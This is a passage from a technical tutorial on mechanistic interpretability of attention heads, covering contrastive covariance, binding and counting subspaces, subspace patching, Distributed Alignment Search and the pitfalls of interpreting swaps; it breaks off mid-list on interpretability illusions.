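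The algebra is exact, but it only moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the tokens. In the fastest-rotating coordinate pair, the same feature at two neighbouring positions produces queries 57 degrees apart, so it can appear along different singular vectors. Fixed singular vectors are therefore easier to interpret in heads that match meaning through slow rotations than in heads that use fast rotations to attend by position.

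## Comparing matched inputs to find what queries and keys share

Contrastive covariance recovered codes that researchers had planted in toy heads. To use it on a language model, they have to write prompts that differ in one property, such as the category of a requested item, and are otherwise as similar as possible.

### Filter heads

Suppose a prompt lists a peach, a bus and a piano and then asks which item is a fruit. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads in the middle layers of Llama-70B that attend from the end of such a prompt to the peach. If the prompt asks for a vehicle, the same heads attend to the bus. The researchers named them filter heads, after the programming operation that selects the items in a list that meet a condition.

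To test whether the query holds the condition, the researchers took two prompts with different lists and different categories. The first might ask for a fruit and the second for a vehicle. They saved the heads' queries at the end of the first prompt and inserted them into a run on the second. The heads then attended to the fruit in the second list. With 79 heads changed together, the model ranked that fruit above every other item in 86% of test cases. The two lists had no items in common, so the query could not have worked by encoding the answer itself. The method still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit.

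In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues inserted the fruit query, then swapped the fruit's key with the key of an item that was neither a fruit nor a vehicle. The model chose that unrelated item in 78% of 552 cases. So the query carries the requested category, and each key carries the category of the item at its position.

The same heads also selected people by profession (84%) and, less reliably, landmarks by country (58%) and people by nationality (50%). They almost always failed to pick out rhyming words (4%). The sum of the queries for fruit and vehicles selected items of either kind in 65% of cases, which makes sense if categories are directions in query space.

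All of this depends on the question coming after the list. When the question came first, inserting a query had almost no effect. In that order, the model can check each item as it reads and mark the one that matches, so at the end it only has to find the mark. Sharma and colleagues added such a mark by copying an item's activations from a prompt that asked for an item in that category, and the model then chose that item.

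### One direction for each category

Sharma and colleagues replaced whole queries and keys, which have 128 dimensions in most current models. Lee and colleagues looked for the part of these vectors that carries the category in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. They wrote 2,000 prompts, each with a list of items from several categories followed by a request for one category, and picked the three heads that attended most to the requested items relative to the rest. They took the query from the last token and counted keys of items in the requested category as matches and keys of all other items as mismatches.

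They calculated a separate contrast for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and each one had rank 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the fruit contrast, every prompt asks for fruit. If the query doesn't depend on which particular items are in the list, the contrast reduces to a product of averages:

$$\Delta C_{\text{fruit}} = \bar q_{\text{fruit}}\,(\bar k_{\text{fruit}} - \bar k_{\text{other}})^T$$

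A single column multiplied by a single row always has rank 1, however many dimensions the model uses to represent fruit.

The average query also includes anything that all of the head's queries have in common. Suppose the average query is $(5, 1)$ for fruit and $(5, -1)$ for animals, with average keys of $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Only the second coordinate distinguishes the categories, but the fruit contrast gives $(5, 1)$ as its query direction, which is mostly the shared part. Adding the two contrasts removes it:

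$$\begin{bmatrix} 5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 5 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

The key directions don't have this problem, because each is already a difference between two averages.

The relations between the categories are more informative. Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the space spanned by the five directions and plotted the three directions of greatest variation. The first separated queries from keys, which may partly reflect such a shared component. Along the other two, queries for a category lined up with the keys of its members. When they plotted the keys of 13 categories, related categories grouped together, for example countries with states and cities, or fruit with other food and liquids.

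They then tested whether the head uses this five-dimensional subspace. In each of 1,000 new prompts, they took the key of a requested item and the key of an item from another category, and swapped only the parts that lay in the subspace. This moved attention from the first item to the second, and moved much more of it than swapping the parts in a random five-dimensional subspace did. But some attention stayed on the first item. Swapping the entire keys would swap their scores, so the remaining attention must depend on parts of the keys outside the five dimensions.

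### How a model links an object to its box

A model could learn a word's category before it reads the prompt, but it has to record bindings between words as it reads. If a prompt states that the jam is in box Z and the hat is in box O, nothing about the word "jam" points to Z. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) traces the study of binding to Feng and Steinhardt, who found in 2024 that models attach a shared binding ID to an entity and its attribute, and that these IDs occupy a low-rank subspace. Later work suggested that the ID is the order in which the pair appears. To answer a question about the jam, the model would identify the position of the jam's pair and retrieve the box at that position.

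Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is only part of the answer. They compared it with two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the identity of the queried word and retrieves whatever is bound to it. In the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has already found the answer, and the model uses a pointer to that word. The three usually agree, so they designed pairs of texts in which they don't:

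| Clause | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

They took the last token's residual stream vector from the second text and inserted it into the first. If the vector carries the order of the queried clause, the model should answer "jam", from the second clause. If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points to the answer in the second text, the model should answer "pie".

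With 20 groups of entities, Gemma 2 2B relied on order at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle, order explained only about 20% of the answers. Many answers that fit none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the one that order would have picked, so the order signal seems to blur. A formula that combined all three mechanisms reproduced the model's predicted probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Order alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every entity as equally likely. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

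Which alternative mechanism the model uses depends on word order, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain information about tea. If the question is who loves tea, lexical matching at "Tim" is therefore impossible, and the model mostly uses the reflexive mechanism. When the answer comes last in its group, as "tea" does here if the question is what Tim loves, its vector can contain information about the earlier words, and the model uses the lexical mechanism instead.

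Position also matters for errors. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tried to predict errors in seven models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on position in the list scored between 0.59 and 0.84, and adding the overlap between the entities' vectors raised the score by less than 0.005. However, errors in this study increased along the list rather than peaking in the middle, so the pattern seems to vary with the task.

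### Separating order from identity

Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the last token's whole vector, which tests what information the vector carries but not where that information is in a head's queries and keys. Lee and colleagues used contrastive covariance to look for separate subspaces for order and lexical information. They wrote 3,000 prompts with nine objects in nine boxes, and kept the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They took queries from the last token and keys from the box labels.

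For order, Lee and colleagues used the same objects in every prompt, shuffled them, and always asked about the same one, whose place in the list therefore varied. The matching key was the box at the queried object's place, and the mismatched keys were the other boxes. In every prompt, however, the matching box holds the queried object, so one of the resulting directions could represent that object rather than its order. They guarded against this by testing the subspace on objects they had not asked about when they calculated it.

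The lexical contrast pairs each prompt with a copy in which the queried object is replaced in both the list and the question, for example by changing "jam" to "pen". Box Z has the same label and position in both versions, and only its contents differ. Z's key from the original prompt matches a query about jam, but its key from the copy does not.

The order contrast usually had rank 2 or 3, and the lexical contrast had rank 9 or 10. Unlike the ranks for categories, these are informative, because the queried order or object varies within each contrast and the rank could have been higher. Nine list positions would need eight or nine dimensions if each had an independent direction. With only two or three, the positions have to share dimensions, perhaps by lying along a curve. Merullo and colleagues' three-dimensional index for list items in GPT-2 small is similar. The lexical rank stopped growing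 once the contrast included enough objects, so the heads seem to match on a compressed version of an object's identity.

On 1,000 test prompts, swapping either the order parts or the lexical parts of two boxes' keys moved some attention from the correct box to the other one. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same sizes had a negligible effect. The two subspaces together therefore largely account for which box these heads attend to, but neither is sufficient alone.

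Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler method, plotting the main directions of variation in the raw queries and keys. Order was visible in the first few directions, but the plot did not show where the lexical information was.

### Dividing an attention score among subspaces

Once the subspaces are known, a researcher can ask how much each contributes to a particular score. Lee and colleagues first project the query onto the order subspace to get $q_{\text{order}}$. They project what is left onto the lexical subspace to get $q_{\text{lex}}$, and call whatever remains unexplained. Because a score is linear in the query, it splits the same way:

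$$q^T k = q_{\text{order}}^T k + q_{\text{lex}}^T k + q_{\text{rest}}^T k$$

In an invented example, a head has three dimensions. The first is the order direction, the second is the lexical direction and the third is neither. The query is $(5, 5, 1)$. The jam is in box Z, and box B comes next in the list.

| Box | Key | Order | Lexical | Unexplained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
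| B | (1.4, 0, −1) | 7 | 0 | −1 | 6 |

If these are the only two boxes, the softmax gives Z 99% of the attention, and an attention map would show the head working perfectly. The split shows that the order part favours the wrong box and the lexical part corrects this. In a real prompt that Lee and colleagues examined, the order part also gave some support to one wrong box, and the lexical part gave some to another.

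When the subspaces overlap, the result depends on which part we remove first. Suppose the lexical direction is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which is 53 degrees from the order direction. For box Z, removing order first subtracts $(5, 0, 0)$ and leaves $(0, 5, 1)$, whose component along the lexical direction is $0.8 \cdot 5 = 4$, so $q_{\text{lex}} = (2.4, 3.2, 0)$. Removing the lexical part first gives a component of $3 + 4 = 7$, so $q_{\text{lex}} = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$, and the order component left over is only $5 - 4.2 = 0.8$.

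| Removed first | Order | Lexical | Unexplained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 5 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Lexical | 0.8 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 11 |

The head and its score are the same in both rows, but order appears to matter a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second. Projecting the query onto the plane that contains both directions gives 10 for order and identity together and 1 for the remainder. This result doesn't depend on which direction is taken first, but it doesn't show how to divide the 10 between them.

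Lee and colleagues remove order first because its subspace has fewer dimensions, so any overlap counts as order. Even so, the head in their example seemed to rely more on identity. They point out that this may only be because the lexical subspace is larger and so captures more of any query. The split also uses only query-side directions, so anything in a key that lies along the order direction counts towards order, even if it is unrelated to order.

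### Shifting queries and keys together

Lee and colleagues' swaps changed keys but not queries. If a head compares a code in the query with the same code in the key, changing either one should redirect its attention, and changing both in the same way should leave its attention where it was. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) ran this test on a harder binding task. Each prompt describes three objects in three boxes, swaps the contents of two boxes, and ends with a question about what one box now contains.

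They averaged a group of heads' queries over 100 prompts with random words, separately for each pair the model had to retrieve from. The difference between two averages estimates the direction that changes the request from one pair to another. They did the same for keys, then added these differences to the queries, the keys or both. The table gives the change in the log ratio of attention on the new pair to attention on the original pair, averaged over 300 examples.

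| Model | Query only | Keys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma 2 9B, shifting the query typically multiplied the ratio by about 14, and shifting both the query and the keys cancelled the effect, as matching predicts. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern, but the effects were small. In the Llama models, the query direction had little effect, and the effect of the keys did not cancel.

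Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama heads carry binding information mainly in their keys, but they acknowledge that differences between averages may miss information stored in a more complex form. Either way, finding a feature in the keys doesn't establish that the query carries a matching copy. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues' evidence about the query side of the order subspace consists of the contrast itself and plots in which queries and keys line up. They used different heads and an easier task than Oh and Demberg, so the two sets of results do not directly conflict.

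### Counting characters on a curve

Two or three dimensions are enough to encode the order of nine boxes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how a head can use such a compact code to compare two quantities. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the usual line width, and predict a break when the next word won't fit.

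The researchers made matched inputs by removing the original line breaks from passages of prose and inserting new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay along a winding curve. Substituting the average for a different count, in these six dimensions only, changed whether the model broke the line.

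A simple number line would not let a head make this comparison. If the query holds the count $i$ along one direction and the key holds the width $k$ along another, their product is proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing as either increases and has no peak where the two are close. On a circle, the comparison is easy. Suppose each character moves a point by 2 degrees, for both the count and the width, and the head rotates the count by a further 10 degrees. The score is then

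$$s = \cos\big(2^\circ\,(k - i - 5)\big)$$

and is highest when five characters remain. This is equally true at character 40 of a 45-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. The peak is broad, since the score is still 0.87 with 20 characters left. The extra bends of a curve in six dimensions help to tell neighbouring counts apart.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and call them boundary heads. The query carries the current count, and the key, at the previous line break, carries the width. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to detect each count and each width, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count's direction was most similar to that of the equal width, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's query and key weights, the similarity rose to nearly 1, and each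 count lined up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern. The boundary heads use different offsets because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves representing character count in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, where three dimensions usually captured over 90% of the variation between averages. The signal was weak in GPT-2, which was also poor at predicting line breaks. The study did not examine attention heads, so it is evidence for the curve but not for the rotation.

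Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested four other quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen 3 4B in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. Bracket depth and table column mostly varied along one dimension. Code indentation varied along two or three, and the size of numbers along four or five, with no clear progression from small to large. They also measured how much each head's query weights rearrange the distances between values. Some Qwen heads strongly rearranged the distances between indentation values while keeping the values in order. The rearrangement was nearly as strong for the size of numbers, but it did not preserve their order. Because they measured only the query side, their results don't show whether any of these heads aligns one quantity with another as the boundary heads do.

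### Choosing the feature in advance

The main objection to matched inputs is that researchers must name a feature beforehand. In the line-breaking study, for example, Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching alone. They didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and began with probes for a single direction. Such a probe accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, so they could not tell from its accuracy that the representation was a curve. They made progress once features from a sparse dictionary, which don't have to be named beforehand, suggested which quantities to study.

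A feature can also be misnamed in a way the contrast doesn't reveal. Fruits differ from vehicles in being edible, natural and small, and a direction that separates them could represent any of these properties. Comparing fruits with vegetables would rule out some alternatives, but researchers can only test the ones they have thought of. A name based on one kind of text may be too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues found that heads which normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line breaks.

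A subspace found with one set of prompts may not carry over to another. Filter heads matter much less when the question comes before the list, so a category subspace found with one layout may have little influence in the other. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a binding subspace whose position varied from one context to another, although the mappings between its positions were consistent.

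The unexplained part of a score gives some protection against these errors, because it shows that the named features are incomplete. But its size can mislead, because only its differences between tokens affect the choice. If it added 20 to the score of every box, most of each score would be unexplained, but the 20 would cancel out in the softmax and the named features would fully account for the choice between boxes. In the first example above, box Z beats box B by 5 points. Order contributes −2 to this lead, identity 5, and the unexplained part 2.

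## Testing subspaces by swapping or removing them

Matched inputs can show that a subspace carries a feature, but the model may not use that feature. To test whether it does, researchers change only the part of an activation that lies in the subspace and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. The key swaps in the binding experiments were tests of this kind.

### Patching and removing a subspace

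Subspace patching needs two inputs, a base that the experimenter modifies and a source that supplies the replacement. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If the activation is $x_b$ on the base and $x_s$ on the source, the patched activation is

$$x' = x_b + V V^T (x_s - x_b)$$

Inside the subspace, $x'$ matches the source. Outside it, $x'$ matches the base.

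Suppose the subspace is the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, with $x_b = (3, 1)$ and $x_s = (1, 5)$. Their components along this direction are 2.6 and 4.6, so patching adds $2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$ to $x_b$ and gives $(4.2, 2.6)$. The patched vector's component along the perpendicular direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$, is still 1.8.

We can remove the subspace by subtracting the base's whole component, which leaves $(1.44, -1.08)$. Many researchers instead set the component to its average over many inputs, as in the head knockouts on the IOI task. If the average is 3.6, the result is $(3.6, 1.8)$.

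### Distributed Alignment Search

Patching tests a subspace that researchers have already identified. Geiger, Wu and colleagues turned this test into a way to find subspaces in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), starts with a causal hypothesis, a simple algorithm with named variables that might describe how the network solves a task.

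They illustrate the idea with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network rotates $(p, q)$ by 20 degrees, which gives the activations $(0.94p - 0.34q,\; 0.34p + 0.94q)$, and answers "true" if these add up to more than 1.8. The hypothesis is that it stores p and q separately. For example, the base could have p false and q true, and the source could have both true. If p took its value from the source, the algorithm would answer "true".

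| Activation | Values | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |
| Base with the source's first neuron | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | false |
| Base with the source's component along (0.94, 0.34) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

Swapping a single neuron gives the wrong answer, but swapping a direction that involves both neurons gives the right one. A researcher who tested only single neurons would therefore have rejected a correct hypothesis.

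DAS finds such directions by training a rotation matrix $R$ while the network's own weights stay fixed. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer $y^*$ that should follow if one variable took its value from the source. The method swaps $k$ of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and adjusts $R$ to make $y^*$ more likely:

$$x' = R^T\big(m \circ R x_s + (1 - m) \circ R x_b\big), \qquad \text{loss} = -\sum \log P(y^* \mid x')$$

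The mask $m$ is 1 for the $k$ swapped coordinates and 0 for the others, and $\circ$ is elementwise multiplication. Rotating the $k$ coordinates among themselves doesn't change $x'$, so DAS identifies a subspace but not individual directions within it.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. IIA needs a baseline because a swap that does nothing still scores 40% if the predicted answer is the same as the base's original answer in 40% of the pairs.

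In one experiment, a small network was given two pairs of objects and had to output true if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The hypothesis was that the network first checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while alignments restricted to groups of neurons reached at most 73%.

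A subspace can score perfectly and still represent something other than the variable it was tested for. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They found a subspace that scored 100% as a representation of whether the first word implies the second. But when they trained another rotation inside this subspace, they found a part that represented the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97% or 98%. The subspace therefore represented the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network scored about 50%, which is chance, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

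### Learning the number of dimensions

DAS requires researchers to choose $k$ in advance. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this requirement with Boundless DAS, which replaces the zeros and ones in the mask with weights that training can adjust. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

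Training adjusts the boundaries and the rotation together while $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. With boundaries at 0 and 3, reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the weight of coordinate 2 from 0.64 to almost 1 and lowers the weight of coordinate 4 from 0.26 to almost 0.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and the model had to say whether the amount was within the range. It was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms that would all solve the task:

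| Hypothesised variable | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 |

Random rotations scored about 0.5 for the first two hypotheses and 0.6 for the others, so the evidence favours the model checking each limit separately. A rotation trained on one price range worked equally well on another. Accuracy was still 0.83 when unrelated text came before the prompt, or when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

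These transfer tests matter because a search over thousands of dimensions can find directions that steer even an untrained network. Boundless DAS scored up to 69% on a randomly initialised model of the same design, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. But the rotation scored 0% on every transfer test.

In successful runs, each variable occupied 5% to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400. A yes-or-no variable could fit in one dimension, so these sizes are better read as upper limits. A low IIA is also hard to interpret, because the model may store the variable in a nonlinear form or use an algorithm that nobody proposed.

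The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) compares methods on this kind of task. In its original results, DAS was best at locating a hypothesised variable, and SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary coordinates.

### Four tests and what they miss

A successful swap is evidence for only one of the properties that researchers want a subspace to have.

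| Property | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Swapping the subspace changes the output as predicted | The model may normally rely on something else |
| Necessity | Removing the subspace destroys the behaviour | Backup heads can hide a real effect, and general damage can look like one |
| Isolation | Swapping the subspace leaves other attributes unchanged | The test covers only the attributes that researchers thought to check |
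| Specificity | Random subspaces of equal size have less effect | A random subspace usually holds much less of the activation |

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests sufficiency and isolation together. For example, replacing the country part of "Paris" with that of "Toronto" should make the model place Paris in Canada without changing the language it gives for the city. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* used DAS subspaces of up to four dimensions to control which of two colours a model reports for an object, but acknowledges meeting this demanding standard only in part.

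Another way to test isolation is to apply a subspace trained for one variable to data designed for another. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* for three explanations of how a model chooses a pronoun for someone such as a technician. The model could use the pronoun the text gave for the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotypical one. They used Boundless DAS to find a subspace of the residual stream for each explanation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the recency subspace scored 0.90, 0.78 and 0.53 on three test sets. The subspace for the stated pronoun scored 0.32, 0.34 and 0.94, and the one for the stereotype scored 0.39, 0.37 and 0.81. The recency subspace is clearly distinct, but the other two have such similar scores that they may be largely the same subspace.

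Showing that a model needs a subspace for one behavior can reveal almost nothing about the subspace's function if removing it also damages other behaviors. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deleted two dimensions from the residual stream at every layer of six models. To measure induction, Wang gave each model a block of random tokens followed by an exact copy and compared the prediction loss on the two. The deletion destroyed 82% to 96% of the improvement on the copy, while deleting two random dimensions destroyed at most 3%. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, the usual unit of prediction loss. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. In the worst case, the model could hardly predict text at all, so its failure at induction is weak evidence of what those two dimensions are for.

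A random subspace is a weak control when it holds much less of the activation than the subspace under study. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random $k$-dimensional subspace contains on average only $k/d$ of an activation's squared length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a random subspace had 0.7% of the effect of removing the one under study. But the studied subspace held a much larger share of the activation, so, as the paper points out, the comparison can't distinguish these particular directions from any others the model uses heavily. A fairer control would be a random subspace that holds an equal share.

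The number of random draws matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* relied on a single random subspace. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* found single draws unreliable in tests that added a direction to the residual stream, so it compared that direction with 20 random directions and tuned the strength of each in the same way.

### In-context addition in Llama 3 8B

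*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin et al., 2025) applied several of these tests to attention heads. Each prompt gave Llama 3 8B five examples of adding the same number $k$, such as "12→19" and "40→47", then a new number to add $k$ to. With $k$ between 1 and 30, the model was right 87% of the time.

For each $k$, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts. They added the averages from chosen heads to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, such as "25→". If the model answers "32", the added vector is enough to convey that $k$ is 7. An optimisation over all 1,024 heads selected 33 whose averages together gave 85% accuracy. For 30 of these heads, they then replaced the averages for each $k$ with a single average over all values of $k$, which preserves general information, such as that the answer is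 a number. Accuracy was still 79%, so the other three heads (13.6, 15.1 and 15.2) carry most of the information about $k$.

In each of the three heads, six directions accounted for 97% of the variation among the 30 averages. Thirty averages can vary in at most 29 directions, so the reduction is from 29 to 6 rather than from the head's full 128. Keeping only these six directions in each head lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

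The six directions can be recombined so that the head's output along each of them rises and falls as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The first four patterns all repeat every ten steps, so they have the same values at 7, 17 and 27 and can encode only the unit digit. The other two encode the rough magnitude. In head 15.2, keeping only the four unit-digit dimensions left most unit digits correct even when the whole answer was wrong. When those four dimensions were removed instead, most of the wrong answers had the wrong unit digit.

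To test whether the three heads are necessary, Hu and colleagues returned to the prompts with five examples and replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over all $k$. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three other heads from the original 33, accuracy nearly always stayed at 86% or above. The three heads therefore matter in normal operation, although this test replaced their whole outputs rather than only the six dimensions. Something else must account for the remaining 43% accuracy.

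The subspace also helped them trace where the information comes from. Head 15.2 collects it mainly from the answers in the examples, and each answer contributes the difference for its own example, even when the examples disagree. The other examples tended to offset errors in one example's contribution, which they interpret as self-correction. However, the correlations between pairs of examples averaged only about −0.17.

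### A position subspace in GPT-2 small

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) identifies five early heads in GPT-2 small (1.2, 1.3, 1.8, 1.10 and 2.7) that write a token's position into the residual stream. GPT-2 already adds position at the start, but these heads write it mostly in new directions. The ten dimensions that contain nearly all of the original position code hold only 0.2% to 19% of the variation in what each head writes about position.

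Three of the heads attend mainly to the first token, whose value is the same wherever the attending token is. They convey position through how much attention they give it. Attention to a sink can therefore carry information.

To test whether the model uses this second code, Adler and colleagues removed a 20-dimensional position subspace from the five heads' outputs and left the original code in place.

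| Removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The position subspace, from the heads that write to it | 0.0117 |
| The same subspace, from layer-1 heads that don't write to it | 0.0003 |
| A random 20-dimensional subspace | 0.0011 |

The 38-fold difference they report compares the first row with the second. But the second row is a weak control, because heads that write little into a subspace lose little when it is removed. The difference is about 11-fold when the comparison is a random subspace. The position subspace holds 88% of the variation in the five heads' combined output, while a random one would hold 2.6% on average. Removing 34 times as much variation did only about 11 times as much damage, so the totals don't show that these directions are unusually important for the amount of variation they hold.

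The pattern of errors is better evidence. The loss rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers and 0.016 for the first token of a word, but only 0.002 for punctuation, and it fell slightly for later parts of words. Attention also changed most in layer 2, just after most of these heads write. The overall effect was small, equivalent to making each correct token about 1.2% less likely.

### Distributed Alignment Search on head outputs

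Both of these studies derived their subspaces from variation in what heads write. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) instead trained DAS directly on head outputs, before the output matrix combines them. They compared sentences such as "I saw what she got", which is complete, with "I saw that she got", which still needs an object. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B, they searched for a single direction whose swap would make the model predict an object instead of a full stop, or the reverse. They trained a separate direction for each layer and token position, so a direction can combine outputs from several heads.

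Comparing a trained direction with a random one is unfair, because training can exploit any difference between the two sentences. Boguraev and Mahowald therefore trained a second direction on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and measured how much more effective the first was. By this measure, head outputs had a strong effect, generally at earlier sites than the feed-forward layers. This fits the view that attention moves the information and feed-forward layers then process it.

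They then applied the learned directions, without retraining, to 33 types of longer sentence, such as "I saw what she went back and got". The swaps worked best on the types where the model itself most clearly distinguished "what" from "that". This transfer makes it less likely that the directions depend on quirks of the training sentences.

### How backup heads hide necessity

Removing a subspace may have little effect if other heads supply the same information, as the backup name movers do in the IOI task. Redundancy affects induction too. When Wang fixed the outputs of GPT-2 small's five known induction heads at their averages, the model lost 60.8% of its improvement on repeated text. Fixing the outputs of a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Most of the extra heads had almost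 no effect individually, so tests of single heads would have missed them.

The addition heads in Llama 3 8B also carry overlapping information. Hu and colleagues got 21% accuracy using the average output of head 15.2 alone, and 85% when they multiplied that output by six. Multiplying the output of head 15.1 by five gave 83%. Each head evidently carries nearly all the information about $k$, but too weakly to determine the answer by itself.

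A small effect from removing a subspace in one head is therefore inconclusive. Researchers can remove the subspace from every head that writes to it, as Adler and colleagues did, or measure the effect on the next head that reads it, before later backup heads can compensate.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A patched activation combines parts of two real activations, but the combination may never occur when the model runs normally. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie on a circle of radius 1. The base activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the source activation is $(1, 0)$, and we replace the base's first coordinate with the source's. The result is $(1, 0.8)$, which has length 1.28 and is not on the circle. A later neuron that fires only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5 never fires on natural inputs, where the sum is at most 1.41, but fires on the patched activation,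 where the sum is 1.8. A change in the output could then come from a neuron that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

Replacing part of a representation with its average can still move it off the curve, since the average of points spread evenly around a circle is the centre. Swapping the whole curved representation at once is safer. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they swapped the character count, so the result stayed on the curve.

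*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how DAS divides an activation into one subspace for each variable and a remainder that should not affect behaviour. The standard training loss depends only on the predicted output, so it does not keep the patched activation close to natural ones.

The addition study has a similar weakness. Multiplying a head's output by six may produce a vector far larger than any the head normally writes. Hu and colleagues also added their vectors about a third of the way through the model's 32 layers, before layers 13 and 15, which contain the three heads, so the layers in between received information about $k$ earlier than these heads normally write it. The 79% accuracy shows that the model can use the heads' outputs to add $k$, but the drop to 43% on ordinary prompts is better evidence that it normally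 does.

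## When a successful swap points to the wrong subspace

A swap can change a model's answer in the predicted way even though the model does not normally use the swapped subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It happens because a patched activation can contain a value that neither input had.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

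A swap along a direction works only if the two inputs differ along it and later layers respond to it. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that one direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources:

- A disconnected direction varies with the feature, but nothing later in the model reads it.
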